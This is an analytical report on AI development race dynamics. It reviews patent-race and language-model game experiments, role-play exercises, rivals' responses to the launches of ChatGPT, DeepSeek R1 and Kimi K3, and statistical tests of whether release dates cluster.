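### Patent races in the laboratory

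Economists have run laboratory race experiments for longer, usually to test theories about patents. In these games, players spend money to move towards an invention. The games don't include a choice about safety, so they bear mainly on prediction 1.

*Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested a theory by the economists Harris and Vickers, which predicts that the leader in a race invests more than the follower. Leaders invested more only when followers were far behind. The theory also predicts that the race becomes a near-monopoly as the gap widens, but this did not happen. Evenly matched players invested more near the finish, but investment rose with progress in general, so the close contest may not have been the cause. Zizzo found only limited support for the theory.

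A later experiment fit the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 two-player races. In each round, players chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and the first to collect 16 points won. Average effort was about 1.7 when the players were tied, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. In theory, a player two or more points behind should give up at once. Followers did reduce their effort, but not all of them quit. Players also tried harder after rounds in which each had gained a point from the other's research, so in the laboratory too, effort caused by spillovers can be mistaken for effort caused by fear of losing.

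*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014), unlike the previous two experiments, varied how much competition the players faced. It did this by changing what two players earned when their technology was equally good. With no competition, they split the profits that a leader would have earned, and with full competition they earned nothing. More competition made level players invest more in getting ahead. It made laggards invest less, especially when the game was likely to end soon, because catching up was worth less.

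The two later experiments suggest that close contests increase effort and that laggards tend to ease off. This is compatible with prediction 3, because laggards can put in less effort and still take more risk. Investing costs a laggard money immediately, whereas an Unsafe move in Fernández Domingos and Han's game paid more immediately. The experiment by Aghion and colleagues is also relevant to the rival explanation, ordinary product competition. Its players hurried when competition increased, even though they could win no decisive prize, only higher profits for as long as they stayed ahead.

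### Language models in the same game

Researchers sometimes use language models as cheap substitutes for human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tried this with Fernández Domingos and Han's game. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote the paper.

The researchers first checked whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payment for a single round. But it correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The researchers compared the play of seven models with people's, but no other model took this full test, so it is unclear how well those seven understood the game.

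The way the game was presented also affected play. In one test, showing players a card with the arithmetic for the current round raised the share of Unsafe moves from 52% to 61%. In another, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story around the game then affected behaviour when P meant Safe but not when Q did, though other differences between runs may have contributed to this result.

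The models also differed greatly from one another in how they responded to risk. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe moves under each maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round, and each figure for a language model comes from ten races.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
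| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

The three Gemini models fit prediction 6 better than people do. Claude Opus 5 changed its behavior most sharply with risk, choosing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk.

A model could choose Unsafe about as often as people did and still play quite differently. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time and people 56%. But when Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each Unsafe move, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. People also varied more. When the researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two.

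Describing the company's executive in the prompt as highly tolerant of risk instead of highly averse to it raised the models' Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relationship with Unsafe play. A researcher who simulates an AI race with language models could therefore get nearly any result by changing the description of the players.

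Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim that more competitors mean less safety. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. As players were added, unsafe play by GPT-5 nano rose from 16% to 27% and then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 83% and 87%. The payments changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

### Role-play exercises

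Role-play resembles the real decisions more closely but allows less experimental control. The best-documented example is Intelligence Rising, in which two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible technologies. A facilitator then decides what happens.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, almost 200 hours in all. It reports that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Teams repeatedly made international agreements, and doubts about whether those agreements would hold also recurred. This fits the worry behind prediction 4, but it also shows that players who know they are in a race will try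 to negotiate a way out, which Prolific players could not do.

These findings are a weak test of race models. They come from the reflections of three senior facilitators, which an expert collected in a structured way, and there were no comparison games that started without a race. Several of the researchers helped design the game, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Because the facilitator decides the consequences of each move, a disaster at the end of a race partly reflects what the facilitator believes about races.

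The players' choices have a similar problem. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, participants try to emulate how political leaders and technology executives might behave. A player who has read that AI companies are racing will probably play an executive who races.

Games like this are better for finding possibilities that a modeller has overlooked, such as a particular way an agreement could fail. They could also test predictions if the organisers randomly varied one feature, such as the size of the leading team's advantage, and whoever judged the moves did not know the hypothesis.

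## How did rivals respond to ChatGPT and to DeepSeek?

Players in laboratory experiments tended to copy a rival's last move. Outside the laboratory, three launches gave AI companies unusually clear occasions to react. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Rivals learned something different from each launch, so race models do not predict the same response to all three.

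### What rivals learned

Competitors learned little about OpenAI's technology from ChatGPT, because it ran on GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI's customers could already use. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought the technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had. The surprise was the demand, with more than a million people trying ChatGPT in its first five days and over 30 million using it about two months later.

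High demand strengthens a race only if it raises the prize, which is the difference in value between first and second place. Suppose a developer values first place at 10 and second place at 5, and its rival has already accelerated. In RAND's model, if accelerating too would raise the developer's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, its expected gain from doing so is (0.5 − 0.3) × 5 = 1. If a bigger market adds 10 to both values, the gain is still 1. If it adds 10 to first place but only 4 to second, because early customers tend to stay, the gain rises to 2.2. A race model therefore predicts hurried launches after ChatGPT if developers believed that the first popular chatbot would keep its users, but so does Choi and colleagues' model of ordinary competition. Higher spending would be even weaker evidence of a race, because companies in any industry invest more when the market turns out to be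 larger than they thought.

DeepSeek's R1 showed that a rival was closer in ability and cheaper than most people had assumed. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, rates R1 roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) for input and $2.19 for output. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much.

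In the Oxford model, a smaller lead makes the leader give up safety for speed. R1's low cost, by contrast, affected all developers, because DeepSeek released the model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download and described how it had built the model. Companies that sell a similar product should respond by cutting prices, and they might spend less on new models if they expect others to reproduce the results cheaply. A developer seeking a decisive advantage should instead use the cheaper methods to train a more powerful model.

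Moonshot charged $3 for input and $15 for output on K3, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above several slightly weaker models. K3 came third on a widely used index of model performance, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It needed many tokens to answer, so running the index on it cost only 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was news mainly because it added a supplier at the frontier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that an additional competitor pushes firms towards speed, while in one version of Gan's model existing labs can become more cautious. Under ordinary competition, the companies that stood to lose customers should have improved their products or cut their prices.

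### Google's code red

Google at first defended its slower pace. At a staff meeting about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that wrong answers posed a greater "reputational risk" to Google than to a small start-up, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

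By Christmas the policy had changed, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had decided to prepare a range of AI products immediately. The change took nine days, according to the New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to drop their usual caution. Li's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* summarises an earlier report that managers had declared a "code red" and moved people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to AI products until a conference in May. The transfers from trust and safety may have left fewer people to check existing services, or they may have put more people to work on making the new products safe.

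Google's slides from January 2023 listed plans for more than 20 new products that year and a version of search with chatbot features, according to Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023). The slides also described a fast-track review called the "green lane" and a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk Google would accept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase".

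On 6 February, Google announced its chatbot, Bard. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, Google said that it often reassessed its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because there was so much excitement about chatbots.

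That month two Google reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today, gives two accounts of what happened next. People with knowledge of the process said that Jen Gennai, the director of Google's responsible innovation group, deleted the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

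This is strong evidence for prediction 1, that developers speed up after a rival's advance. In December 2022 Google's managers dropped the caution they defended to staff that same month, and they linked the change to ChatGPT. They chose to review products faster and accept more risk, which fits prediction 2, that safety effort falls as the contest tightens. It is less clear how much testing Google skipped. In a recording that The New York Times reviewed, Gennai recalled Walker telling the review council that AI was now the company's priority. She also said that some executives had promised to maintain their safety standards.

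It is also unclear how long Google would otherwise have waited. It described an early chatbot, Meena, in 2020, but its managers refused to release it. The company later considered releasing Meena's successor, LaMDA, at a conference in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine also said that Google had planned a full release for the end of that year. In August 2022, Google let the public try a limited version, and it had been demonstrating AI search answers internally since the start of the year.

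*Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Pichai has since suggested Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. He has an obvious reason to make Google look less surprised than it was, and his managers had turned down earlier requests to release one. If he is right, though, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by months rather than years.

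Google's reasons for hurrying were mostly commercial. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements, so Google had a reason to hold its own back, much like the established disk drive makers in Igami's study. That reason weakens once a competitor offers the new product. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics until the company forced her out, suggested that Google might now take more risk because it saw a threat to its core business. Ordinary product competition explains Google's hurry at least as well as a race to AGI does. The dangers people discussed were mostly false answers, abuse and users' emotional attachment to chatbots, none of which would ruin every competitor as the disaster in race models does.

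### Plans that predated ChatGPT

Most of what looks like Microsoft's response to ChatGPT began before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In the summer of 2022, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. Microsoft employees were already writing warnings about a planned chatbot that year, well before ChatGPT appeared. In October, the company moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. After ChatGPT's release, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in early 2023, launched the new Bing in February and laid off the team's last members in March. Attributing the drop in its ethics staff between September 2022 and April 2023 to ChatGPT would therefore be a mistake, because the decline started before the release. Microsoft also said that hundreds of its employees still worked on ethics.

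These earlier plans do not rule out a race, because Microsoft may already have been racing Google. When the new Bing launched, Nadella said that "the race starts today" (Semafor) and told The Verge that he hoped to make Google "dance" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Both comments were also good publicity for a search engine that had long been a distant second.

An internal email is better evidence of what Microsoft's managers believed. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. In his view, the first company to introduce a product at such times wins in the long run simply because it started first, and the difference can be a matter of weeks. He evidently thought the prize was large, though it was customers rather than a decisive strategic advantage. But the email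 shows one executive's opinion, and he may have exaggerated to motivate his colleagues.

OpenAI had also hurried to release ChatGPT itself. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reprints a New York Times column by Kevin Roose about the weeks before the launch. OpenAI's staff had spent the year preparing GPT-4, which they planned to release in early 2023 with a few chatbots. In mid-November, executives told them to release a chatbot based on an older model within two weeks. Some executives feared that rivals would launch chatbots first, and they also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4. ChatGPT came out thirteen days after the instruction.

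ChatGPT's launch, which set off Google's code red, was thus partly a response to launches that OpenAI expected from others. This supports prediction 1, though an event study would miss this kind of response. It also makes ChatGPT a poor natural experiment, because the shock came from a company that was already watching its competitors rather than from outside the industry.

Some of those competitors had working chatbots. Meta released BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, later said people found it boring because Meta had made it safe. In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model for summarising scientific research, and withdrew it after three days of criticism. After ChatGPT's success, some Meta employees wrote internal memos urging the company to approve AI products faster. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, said the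 company always tried to review products efficiently but that making the right decisions came first. The memos show pressure from staff, which is weaker evidence than the change of policy at Google.

Anthropic had a chatbot roughly comparable to ChatGPT about three months before OpenAI's launch. It held the chatbot back partly because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid triggering a race, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, according to NDTV. The timing fits the idea that holding back a product no longer serves its purpose once a rival has launched, although Anthropic might have chosen that month anyway.

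Reuters reported in January 2023 that the Chinese company Baidu was preparing a chatbot similar to ChatGPT for March. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on 16 March, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Baidu had been developing its Ernie language models since 2019, so ChatGPT did not start that work, but it plausibly affected Baidu's decision to turn the models into a public chatbot and to do so quickly.

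The claim that ChatGPT started the AI race is therefore too strong. Markoff and Lohr (2016) had already described large technology companies fighting a "platform war" over AI, whose winner might dominate the industry for years. An article in Fortune described Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as its entry into an arms race with Alphabet. Journalists call many things races, but the products companies were preparing in 2022 show that the rivalry was real. ChatGPT's clearest effect was to shorten the time large companies were willing to wait before releasing what they had.

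### Money and secrecy after ChatGPT

Investment followed quickly. Microsoft was putting $10 billion into OpenAI, and by early February 2023 Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. Technology share prices were falling at the time, so a general boom cannot explain the new enthusiasm. Google laid off 12,000 people in January, and Pichai's message to staff explaining the company's priorities twice mentioned its early investments in AI. But investors had just seen millions of people adopt a new product, which would have given them reason to fund several AI companies even if those companies ignored one another.

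Google also became less open about its research. In February 2023 Dean told its AI researchers to stop sharing their work freely with outsiders. They had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Under the new policy, Google would release papers only after it had been able to use the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. One reason was concern that Google's publications had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

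OpenAI became more secretive as well. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been wrong to share its research so widely, because AGI would eventually be too powerful to give away. His argument was about safety, but secrecy also protected OpenAI's lead.

A company may keep profitable knowledge to itself even when it is not in a race. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) compared major language models with the best open models available when each was released. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a new model openly for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on a 100-point benchmark. Habibi explains this as a trade-off between selling access now and letting outsiders help improve the technology. Large technology companies were more willing than other firms to release models openly, which fits this explanation because they can use improvements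 across many products.

Google and Meta made opposite choices about openness after ChatGPT, and the differences between their businesses explain those choices better than a shared response to a race would. Google restricted access to its research in the same month that Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, a large language model, with researchers. Habibi finds that research activity among language-model specialists increased after LLaMA's release. Google's secrecy may have slowed its rivals, while Meta's release helped them.

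### DeepSeek R1

Some developers may have started to respond to DeepSeek's R1 before it drew wide attention. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 in November 2024 and the base model, V3, on 26 December. R1 itself was available for a week before US technology shares fell sharply. *From Code Red to Code Red*, a newsletter article from December 2025, gives these dates.

The cost was also less certain than the headlines implied. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 had cost $5.576 million, counting only the rented computing power for the final run. A later paper put the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 at about $294,000. Neither figure includes earlier research or failed experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek's total costs at $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion, including about 50,000 Nvidia chips. But rivals could verify that the model worked well and that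 DeepSeek was selling access to it very cheaply.

The most direct evidence on whether rivals sped up is a promise by Altman, who wrote on X in late January 2025 that he found the new competition invigorating and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Four days after the fall in share prices, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. But it had announced in December that it hoped to launch o3-mini around the end of January, so the release date shows little about whether DeepSeek sped up the launch. Altman's post may still have applied to later models.

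The releases that followed are also hard to attribute to R1. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February, o3 on 16 April and GPT-5 on 7 August. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. GPT-4.5 came from a project code-named Orion, which had run into trouble long before R1, and it launched later than Microsoft had expected, which was by mid-2024. The dates alone don't show which of the other models would have come out later without DeepSeek, and several developers were already releasing models frequently before January 2025.

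Price changes fit ordinary competition more clearly. OpenAI priced o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, twice R1's price but less than a tenth of o1's. In June it cut the price of o3 by 80%. In China, Baidu announced in February that it would make Ernie Bot free from April. The cost of running AI models was already falling before R1, so DeepSeek does not explain every price cut. But sellers usually cut prices when a cheap substitute appears, whether or not they hope to reach AGI first.

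R1's effect on openness is easier to trace. Soon after the launch, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI needed a different approach to open source. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Baidu, which had long defended closed models, said in February 2025 that it would release Ernie 4.5 openly. Other Chinese developers released strong open-weight models that year, including Alibaba's Qwen3 in April, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 in July, and MiniMax's M2 in October. Taboga also mentions Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models among the US releases, but the Gemma programme cannot have been a response to R1, because Google released the first Gemma in February 2024.

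This pattern fits Habibi's results. A strong free model reduces the lead that other companies can charge for, so they lose less by giving away models of their own. The pattern fits a race for a decisive advantage less well, since a developer in such a race would not want to help competitors. OpenAI limited that help by keeping its best models closed and releasing ones small enough to run on modest equipment. A company can compete for users with a free model while racing at the frontier, so gpt-oss is evidence about only part of OpenAI's strategy.

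Large technology companies did not cut their planned spending after DeepSeek released R1. On 24 January, four days after the release and just before the fall in share prices, Meta announced that it would invest $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025, and it reaffirmed the plan to investors the following week. In early February, Alphabet announced investment of about $75 billion, well above the previous year's figure. Later that month, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, over $50 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. These commitments make it unlikely that cheaper training had persuaded the large companies to build less. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

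Racing developers would behave like this, but so would companies that expected lower prices to attract many more users. Taboga looks at OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to different models. Its users processed 0.53 trillion tokens in the week that R1 came out, and 58 trillion in a week of July 2026. Use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost fortyfold, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Demand of this kind can justify more data centres even if there is no decisive prize to win. The companies had also planned much of their investment before R1, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's US rivals had by then spent tens of billions of dollars catching up with it.

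There is little evidence on safety. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published a safety report, and the report lacked important test results. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert quoted in Fortune, said this suggested Google had not finished testing, but he also said Google might publish results only once a model was available to all its users. Google described the model as a preview at the time. Either way, Google had several strong US competitors in early 2025, and nothing connects the missing results to DeepSeek in particular.

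### Kimi K3 and the reserve-model conjecture

When Moonshot launched K3, it claimed the model was competitive with Claude Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability in practice. The launch still attracted so many customers that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days and temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions. This reduced the threat to US companies, because Moonshot could not immediately serve all the customers its model's quality might have won. Investors seem to have thought other Chinese developers were in the most danger, since shares of Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell most.

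A few days after K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the performance index. Google also soon introduced several models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which was fast and efficient for its ability. Some commentators suggested that US companies hold back finished models and release them when a competitor advances. Taboga writes that the timing fits this idea but that no public evidence confirms it.

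Training a frontier model can take months, so Anthropic and Google must have trained these models before K3 came out. Moonshot's launch could have affected their release dates, prices or last few days of preparation, but it could not have caused the research behind them. If the companies did bring the launches forward, they released existing technology sooner. That is a narrower reaction than in most race models, where rivals speed up development.

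Coincidence is also a plausible explanation. According to *From Code Red to Code Red*, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released six notable models in total between 17 November and 18 December 2025. At that rate, some US developer would probably have launched a model soon after K3 without any influence from Moonshot.

OpenAI had its own "code red" in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Altman told employees to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to delay other projects, including advertising. He wrote that a new reasoning model, due the following week, already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to a report that Goldman summarises. OpenAI evidently had a model nearly ready when Google released Gemini 3, as developers always do, because they need time to test what they have trained. The reserve-model conjecture also requires that a company finish testing a model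 and then wait for a competitor to move before releasing it.

A company that delays releasing a model loses sales and risks being overtaken. But waiting may also help it, because rivals can collect a public model's answers and train their own models on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it used such data to train K3. A developer that takes this danger seriously might keep its best model private until competition forces it to release the model. It would have this reason to wait both in a race and in an ordinary market.

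K3 also reopened the argument about openness, because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights on 27 July. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, acknowledged that K3 seemed very good but warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Eight days after the launch, a large group of US technology companies, including most of the country's AI labs, signed an open letter defending open weights. Both positions have a commercial side, since companies that sell access to closed models lose when customers can get something similar free, while companies that sell chips or cloud services may gain.

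There is less evidence on spending and safety. Demand for AI chips did not fall after K3, according to Taboga, but the study appeared three months after the launch, a short time for changes to show in budgets that companies set far in advance. The quick US releases would matter for safety if developers had shortened their tests to achieve them, but a company with a tested model in reserve could have launched it without doing so. Dated test records and internal messages about the launch could show which happened. Tests of a model held in reserve would have ended well before K3 appeared, whereas tests of a rushed model would have continued until the launch or stopped early because of it.

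## Do developers time releases to their rivals' launches?

AI companies now launch so often that most releases closely follow another company's, so the quick US releases after Kimi K3 may have been coincidental even though they looked like responses to it. To tell the difference, we need to know how often each company launches and how many launches would fall close together by chance.

### How often developers launch

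Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* counts 223 language models that ten developers released between June 2018 and July 2026. The annual total rose from 21 in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts only the flagship models of seven developers. The average gap between those releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026.

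The gap between launches can shrink this much without any developer speeding up. Suppose four developers each launch a flagship four times a year, an average of one launch every 23 days. If six more companies join at the same pace, the gap falls to 9 days. If all ten also follow each flagship with a cheaper version, it falls to less than 5 days, although each company still takes three months to produce a new flagship.

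Both changes have happened. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of developers with a model above 50 on the company's Intelligence Index rose from two in early June 2026 to six by mid-July. Counting variants distorts the totals even more. LMMarketCap's *Model Release Velocity* tracker, which counts every variant, put OpenAI's recent rate at 6.7 models a month in October 2026. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which leaves out minor updates, gives OpenAI five releases a year. Segreto attributes part of the latest fall in the average gap between releases to developers that stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once.

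Following each developer separately is more informative. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used benchmark results collected by the research group Epoch AI to measure how long developers take to beat their own best scores. They averaged the gaps between records on each benchmark, then took the median across benchmarks. A cheap model variant affects this measure only if it sets a record for its developer.

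| Developer | Major releases, 2023 to June 2026 (SwiftAlerts) | Major releases in the last 12 months of that period (SwiftAlerts) | Median months between own benchmark records (Dave and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | no figure |
| xAI | not counted | not counted | 3.0 |

Meta's median is long partly because it has results on only 9 of the 20 benchmarks. OpenAI's mean of 4.4 months is well above its median because the company went much longer between records on a few benchmarks.

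The medians pool several years, so they can't show whether any developer is speeding up. SwiftAlerts finds that Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. Google's was flat until a burst in 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta's fell to zero before the company resumed releases in July 2026 with Muse Spark 1.1. This pattern fits race models in which laggards get discouraged, and the laboratory patent races in which followers reduced their effort. But as SwiftAlerts points out, more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern, and so would engineers using their company's own AI to build the next model. The counts are also so small that a different definition of a major release could change the pattern.

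Large advances have not become more frequent lately. The venture capitalist Tunguz finds no upward trend in major developers' monthly releases since November 2025. Tunguz also finds a median of about three and a half months between jumps of at least three points in the best Intelligence Index score. In Keenable's list, the gap between models that took the outright lead on the benchmark fell to 15.8 days and then rose to 28.2.

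### How much clustering would chance produce?

Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each launches at random times, on average once every 90 days. The expected number of rival launches in the week after any release is 4 × 7/90 = 0.31, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.31), or 27%. If we include the week before the release, the expected number doubles to 0.62 and the probability rises to 46%. Nearly half of all releases would therefore fall within a week of a rival's launch even if the companies ignored each other. Launches exactly 90 days apart would give almost the same figures, 28% and 49%.

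Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, "just one week after" Anthropic's latest model. On these assumptions, a rival launch would follow more than a quarter of all releases this closely by chance.

To show that developers react to their rivals, the share of releases followed by a rival's launch within a week would have to exceed the 27% by more than chance could plausibly explain. In a sample of 30 releases, that means at least 13 at the usual 5% significance level. In a sample of 100, it means at least 35.

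Nobody appears to have published this test for AI launches, but the release calendar that Borri and colleagues compiled for their study of share prices allows a rough version. It lists 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026, with a source for each date. Six of them were followed within seven days by a release from another of the five developers. About six would be expected if each developer had launched at random at its own average rate. Within two weeks, the count rises to 12, compared with 10 or 11 expected by chance.

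The calendar therefore shows no excess clustering, though it could easily miss a modest effect. The one-week test would have needed ten cases out of 29 to reach significance, against an expected six. The result also depends on which releases are counted. The calendar includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of 5 February 2026 but not the coding model that OpenAI launched the same day. Reactions could also cancel out in the total if some developers hurry to answer a rival while others wait for a quieter week.

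Even striking clusters of launches are less unusual than they look. In July 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot all launched models within eight days. Segreto reports that seven developers together launched an average of one model every eight days. If launches at that pace were timed by chance, about 6% would be followed by three or more from rivals within eight days, which would happen two or three times a year.

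Sources also disagree about release dates. Artificial Analysis says SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 arrived on 8 July, while *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives 16 July, the day Kimi K3 launched. An eight-day error can change whether a test counts two launches as falling within a week of each other.

### Conferences, holidays and leaks

Some launches in Borri and colleagues' calendar may also bunch together because developers release models at scheduled conferences. Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash at I/O, its annual developer conference, on 14 May 2024, one day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Google had announced the conference date long before, so if either company timed its launch to the other's, it was probably OpenAI, even though a simple count would treat Google as the follower. Amazon likewise introduced new models at its re:Invent conference in December 2024 and December 2025.

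Holidays give companies a common deadline. MiniMax, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba all released models between 12 and 16 February 2026, just before the Lunar New Year on the 17th. In 2025, when the holiday began on 29 January, DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba released models on 20, 22 and 28 January. A developer might want people to have its product before a holiday whatever its rivals do, or it might fear that people will spend the holiday using a rival's product instead. The release dates are consistent with either motive. US developers follow a similar pattern around Christmas. Three of the six near-misses in the calendar began with launches in November 2025, and after GPT-5.2 on 11 December none of the five developers had another listed release for eight weeks.

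Common shocks such as chip deliveries and technical advances could explain why several launches fall in the same quarter, but they are unlikely to explain why two fall on the same afternoon. For marketing reasons, companies want to announce things when journalists and customers are at work, which leaves fewer possible launch days and makes coincidences more common than the simple calculation implies.

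Advance knowledge of rivals' launch dates is harder to separate from a race, because a developer can use it to launch first. Betting markets are one possible source of this knowledge. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that one on which week GPT-5 would be released began to move on 3 and 4 August 2025, before the launch on 7 August. Outside testers are another possible source. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 to companies including Notion, Shopify and Zoom several weeks before its release, and some of them may also deal with other AI developers.

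Statistics on launch dates may therefore never settle the question, which leaves the evidence on individual decisions.

### OpenAI's code red

GPT-5.2 is the best-documented recent case of a developer changing a release date. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff on 1 December. On 5 December, according to a copy of the article on techyes, The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but had moved the launch up to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. OpenAI released the model on 11 December.

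OpenAI had originally planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December, so competition brought the launch forward by at most 20 days, or less if OpenAI wanted to avoid Christmas. GPT-5.2 came out 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come out 97 days after GPT-5. Without the change of date, the gap would still have been at most 49 days, so something else must explain most of the drop from 97.

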